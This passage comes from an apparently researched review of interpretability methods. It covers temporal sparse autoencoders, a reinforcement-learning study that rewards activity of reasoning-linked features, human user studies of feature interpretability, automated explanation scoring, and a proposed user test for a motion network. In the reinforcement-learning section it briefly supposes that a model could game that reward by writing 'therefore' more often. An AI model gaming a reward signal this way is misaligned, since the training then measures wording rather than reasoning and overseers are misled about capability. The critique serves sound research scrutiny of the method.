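$$h_j^{(t)} = h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\big(a_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)}\big).$$

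The state keeps a share $\lambda_j$ of its old value at each token. Training sets $\lambda_j$ for every feature, so nobody has to assign features to a slow or a fast group beforehand. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, half of an activation's effect remains after about seven tokens. With $\lambda_j = 0.13$, a typical value on Pythia, less than 2% remains after two tokens. The values form a continuous range with a small tail of slow features, which suggests that a single boundary at 20% is somewhat arbitrary.

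The researchers joined sentences on four subjects and compared the features of different tokens. For the running states of the slowest features, average similarity was 0.57 higher between tokens from the same sentence than between tokens from different sentences. The difference was only 0.03 for those features' activations at single tokens, and 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level group. In this example, the features reflected the subject mainly when the method accumulated their activity over many tokens.

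Some of this would happen with any features averaged over time. Averaging an ordinary sparse autoencoder's activations with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.9 raised the score for predicting the subject from 0.79 to 0.91 (chance is 0.5), while the Persistent SAE scored 0.83. But simple averaging made the reconstruction much worse and didn't show which features to read. Using only the slowest 1% of its features, the Persistent SAE still scored 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a random 1% of the simple averages.

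### Predictable and new components

Instead of sorting features by how quickly they change, one can divide each hidden state into what the earlier text predicts and what is new. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, do this with a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis:

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

$D$ is a shared set of directions. An attention layer, which takes a weighted combination of earlier tokens, computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder as the new code $z_{n,t}$. The attention weights depend partly on the current token, so the predictable part is not predicted from earlier tokens alone.

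Lubana and colleagues show that ordinary sparse autoencoders implicitly assume that features at different tokens are independent. But in Gemma, the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state. Their method assumes independence only for the new component. They acknowledge that this assumption may also be false, since new information at one token could well be related to new information at the next.

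To test the division, they separated Gemma's hidden states into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured each code's similarity to each part, with a maximum of 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, and the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary sparse autoencoders were in between, at 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. The two codes therefore differ in speed, much more clearly than the Temporal SAE's groups did in Luo and colleagues' results.

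The slow, predictable code also captures some grammar. Lubana and colleagues used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "the old" are the people and "man" is the verb. The predictable code related the words according to the correct grammatical reading, while ordinary sparse autoencoders followed the misleading one. Grammar that connects distant words depends on context, so a method that separates context from new information will group some grammar with context. This result is direct evidence against equating slow features with meaning and fast features with syntax.

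The predictable component is also hard to interpret one feature at a time because it isn't sparse. When Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves, the combined code had about 2,700 active features per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma, compared with about 20 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. People can see the component's structure by comparing whole codes, for example to find where one event in a story ends and the next begins, but this doesn't explain its individual features.

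### Larger models

Bhalla and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using only t-SNE plots after a fifth of the usual training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Beyond Token Scale*, where they trained a Temporal SAE and several alternatives on Qwen3.5-9B, using a billion tokens of text and 65,536 features.

One test used features to match pairs of passages that came from the same document but shared few words. The Temporal SAE ranked the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result of any token-by-token method. An autoencoder trained to predict one passage's average hidden state from its neighbour's reached 77.0%. Both methods learn from what nearby text has in common, but the second compares stretches of 32 to 512 tokens.

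Another test concerned backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. Cue words such as "wait" often mark it, but they also appear without it, as in "Please wait by the entrance." When the researchers removed the cue words, the Temporal SAE and the ordinary SAE each found less than 5% of the cases of backtracking. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the average of a passage found 66%. Backtracking is a matter of meaning, but it happens at a particular point in the text, so a group of features selected for staying the same is unlikely to encode it.

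Wang and colleagues also checked whether randomly chosen features represented a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. Of the features trained on passage averages, 34.8% passed, about twice the 17.2% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Training on longer stretches of text can therefore improve single features as well as groups, although about two thirds of the features still failed.

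Model size may also affect where the boundary should be. Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs on ten models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that larger models generally had slower features. In the Pythia family, the median $\lambda_j$ rose from 0.125 in the smallest model to 0.338 in the largest. A fixed 20% could select quite different kinds of features in different models.

### Using the split to train a model

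*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) relies on the split to study how language models learn mathematics by trial and error, as a program checks their final answers. It uses one fixed Temporal SAE to compare models trained on easy, medium and hard problems, and decodes from the high-level group alone. The paper assumes that this group is stable and that the other changes rapidly.

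In the study, a feature counts as related to reasoning if it responds more strongly to a fixed list of reasoning words than to other words, and does so across many of them. By this measure, training on hard problems produced 35 new reasoning features that the other models lacked, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. The method was chosen for its stable, high-level features, but the features that hard problems strengthened included some that depend on particular symbols, such as the letters that name points in geometry and the subscripts in formulas.

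The method then uses the features in training. When all of a model's attempts at a problem receive the same mark, it ranks them by how active the reasoning features are. If those features track words more than reasoning, a model could increase its reward by writing "therefore" more often. A model trained this way averaged 38.4% on five mathematics tests, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training on all the problems. Most of the gain came from the AIME 2024 competition, where the score was 16.7% instead of 10.0%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference is two correct answers, which is too few to show that the features measure reasoning.

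## Can people read the groups?

An engineer may still learn nothing from the 32 numbers in an invariant group, even if the group is stable, free of leakage and correctly labelled. Only a test with people can show whether they understand the numbers, and few researchers run one. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found human studies in 128 (0.7%) of the 18,254 papers they collected on explainable or interpretable AI. They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some.

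Good performance can't replace a test of whether people understand the features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 comparison of sparse and dense features for representing words. Both predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but in a test of whether people could make sense of the features, the sparse ones scored 92% and the dense ones 46%.

### What a fair test needs

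A test of whether people understand features should be hard to do well on without understanding them, but such a test is difficult to design. In a common design, participants see some images that activate a feature strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this test for two networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other, probably because they could still rule out images that resembled the weakly activating ones. The published ranking of the two networks reversed when their scores were measured from these baselines.

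A score also means little without a second representation to compare it with. People can learn a lot about a network from example inputs and the network's answers, so an explanation based on features should be more useful than examples alone.

### Matching a target with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people one slider for each latent feature. A decoder turned the slider settings into an input, and participants tried to match a target that the same decoder had produced. They could skip a target after 30 seconds.

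One dataset contained simple shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and position. The other contained curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. The researchers compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose five features were the true factors. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online used all three models.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
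|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, the disentanglement scores ranked the models in the same order as the share of targets participants matched. This is good evidence that disentanglement can help people, although three models per dataset are too few to show how closely the scores and the share matched are related. Differences in score were a poor guide to how much easier a model was to use. For the shapes, the mutual information gap rose only from 0.03 for the autoencoder to 0.09 for the VAE, while the share of targets matched more than tripled. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but participants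 found one nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the other about as easy as the ground truth. In a pilot study, one participant noticed that two of the shape VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, which was confusing. The curve VAE had one slider for slope and another for height.

People can also match a target by trial and error, moving each slider until the match stops improving. Ross and colleagues saw participants do this when they couldn't work out what the sliders meant. Trial and error was slow, so the time limit makes the task a better, though still imperfect, measure of understanding.

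An easier task gave misleading results. Participants looked at example inputs and guessed whether a hidden feature was low, medium or high. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the ground truth. People in the pilot study said they had matched the pictures without trying to understand the features.

Ross and colleagues also tested something close to an invariant and variant split. They trained a model on labelled handwritten digits, so that one feature encoded the digit and the others encoded its style. Participants matched 73% of the targets with this model, compared with 62% for a similar model without the digit feature and 38% for a plain autoencoder. The advantage over the autoencoder may be understated, because the researchers excluded people who matched no targets.

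In separate interviews, participants called the digit feature "number", "digit" or "class". They mostly recognised one style feature as rotation or skew, but their names for another included "up", "widthish" and "paint white". So people could read the group that held the digit, but only part of the group that held the style. However, a single feature trained on digit labels is much easier to read than 32 features trained to be invariant. Participants' average rating of their own understanding also fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5 when the representation grew from five features to ten, with five people in each condition. Ross and colleagues suspect that people can't interpret 100 features at once unless only a few matter at a time, and Shen and colleagues' motion network has 128 features.

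### Finding out what a classifier uses

Matching a target requires some understanding of the decoder, but an engineer investigating a misclassified window needs to know what the classifier relied on. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 240 people could identify what a classifier relied on to distinguish two kinds of imaginary animal. The animals differed in the position of their legs. In the training images, the researchers also linked the kind of animal to its colour and the shape of its blocks, but not to its posture or the background. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

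Each participant saw one of three explanations. The baseline was a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output. For the second, the researchers moved an image's features in the direction that changed the classifier's answer, then ran the network backwards to show the altered image, which they could do because the network was invertible. The third highlighted the image regions that corresponded to automatically found concepts. These are the percentages of correct judgements among the 192 people whose answers the researchers kept.

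| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of examples | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered images | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The altered images had no significant overall advantage over the grid. The concepts did worse than guessing, partly because a highlighted region can't show whether the colour or the shape matters when both occupy the same pixels.

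The altered images made the animal's colour easier to identify. But changing the features also changed the background, about a tenth as much as the colour, which led 12 participants to think the background mattered. A variant group that encoded mostly orientation and a little of the activity could mislead people in the same way.

They were also partly right about the background, since changing it reversed the classifier's prediction for 2.6% of images, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

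### Recent studies of learned features

In their main study, Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features from six image models with 377 participants. After seeing examples, people either clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new image or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from an ordinary supervised model scored 86 and features from DINOv2, a newer model, scored 71, the lowest of the six. Yet participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, so asking people whether they understand a feature can't replace testing them.

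Models whose features were active in small, confined regions were easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. If the same is true of motion data, people may find orientation hard to interpret, because it affects the readings throughout a window.

In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw a concept that a model had learned and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 52% for two other methods. Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time. Sixt and colleagues consider tasks like this too simple, because recognising a concept doesn't require understanding what the model does with it.

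Other studies measure preferences or compare tools. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three small studies in which people chose between explanations, selected concepts relevant to an image and rated descriptions. *LatentGandr* (2026) uses a reconstruction task like that of Ross and colleagues, but to compare two interfaces for exploring an image generator. *LatentVerse* (2026) presents a tool for examining which information is shared across data types and which is specific to one, a distinction close to that between invariant and variant groups. In its survey, users judged whether the tool was useful.

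None of these studies directly tests whether people can read the invariant and variant groups. Wu and colleagues used dataset labels to judge interpretability, and Liu and colleagues inspected images themselves.

A test of groups should also let people compare features, because a problem may not be visible in any one feature alone. In *DECODE* (2026), a participant examined a language model feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature was active only on "state". Each feature's description was accurate, and only comparing the two revealed that the boundary between them was arbitrary.

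### Automated scores and human judgement

Human studies are expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge how well a description fits a feature, as in the tests of Temporal SAEs. Human and automated judgements agree fairly well on narrow questions. In *C²R* (2026), three people judged 30 features that a language model had also judged. Their individual predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74.

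*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. To test the score, 71 people looked at the images for two features and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Their choices agreed with the score 79.0% of the time overall, 93.5% when the two features' scores were far apart, and only 55.7% when they were close. A small difference in score is therefore a poor predictor of which feature people will find more focused.

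A high score may not depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a language model reads a description and a text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. For GPT-2, a small language model, the examples that didn't fit had an average of 3.6 marks, and those that did had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counted marks, given the number in the examples that didn't fit. It scored 0.969, where guessing scores 0.5, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. This doesn't show that those models counted marks, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings of methods are wrong. In a different test without such clues, another scorer's predictions correlated with the features' real activity at 0.331 when it read the right description and at 0.013 when it read another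 feature's.

The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a more basic problem. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that doesn't distinguish it from a trained network is weak evidence that people would understand what the trained network has learned. Automated scores can also be too low. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows features that have low scores but look interpretable to a human reader. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard measures did not correlate with one another or with a score based on descriptions.

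### A user test for the motion network

Shen and colleagues state that practitioners can monitor the groups and diagnose failures, which implies that the groups help people anticipate what the network will do. A study could test this with engineers who work with sensor data.

In each trial, a participant would see a window, its true activity, the network's answer and one of the displays below. They would then read about a change a computer will make to the window, such as turning the phone over, speeding up the steps or weakening the movement, and predict whether the network's answer will change. The experimenter can check the prediction by making the change and running the network again.

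For each kind of change, the answer should change in half of the trials. If the windows were chosen at random, someone who always predicted "no change" would be right about 95% of the time for rotations, because the network is so consistent. The windows should also cover the full range of feature values. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for testing descriptions only on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly.

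People need to see motion data in a form they can read. In *QuAnTS* (2025), 105 people watched animated human figures and chose "not recognized" for only 7.7% of the actions. One phone doesn't record enough to animate a whole body, so participants would see the acceleration curves and an animation of the phone's tilt. For each group, the display would show the ten windows whose features in that group are most similar to the current window's, instead of raw feature values.

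| Condition | Network | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups | Structured | Ten similar windows for the invariant group and ten for the variant group |
| Sham groups | Structured | The same, after randomly dividing the 128 features into 32 and 96 |
| Examples only | Structured | Twenty windows sorted by the network's answer and confidence |
| Unsplit, sham groups | Trained on rotated data without a split | As for sham groups |
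| Unsplit, examples only | Trained on rotated data without a split | As for examples only |

The sham groups would have the same labels as the real ones, but the sham invariant group would contain only about eight invariant features on average. The unsplit network needs its own examples-only condition because its answers may be easier or harder to predict from examples alone than the split network's.

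The main outcome would be the percentage of correct predictions over 24 trials. Participants would also rate their confidence. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, a study with 60 people per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points. Suppose the researchers decide beforehand that a gain of less than eight points wouldn't be useful. The result would then count against the interpretability claim if the entire 95% confidence interval for the advantage of real groups over examples were below eight points, which would require an observed advantage of less than about 2.5 points.

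The same result against the sham groups would suggest that any benefit came from seeing similar windows, regardless of how the features were split. If the real groups improved on examples no more than the unsplit network's sham groups did, training with a split would not have made the network easier to read. Higher confidence without better predictions would be the worst outcome for the claim, because engineers would trust their diagnoses more without being right more often.
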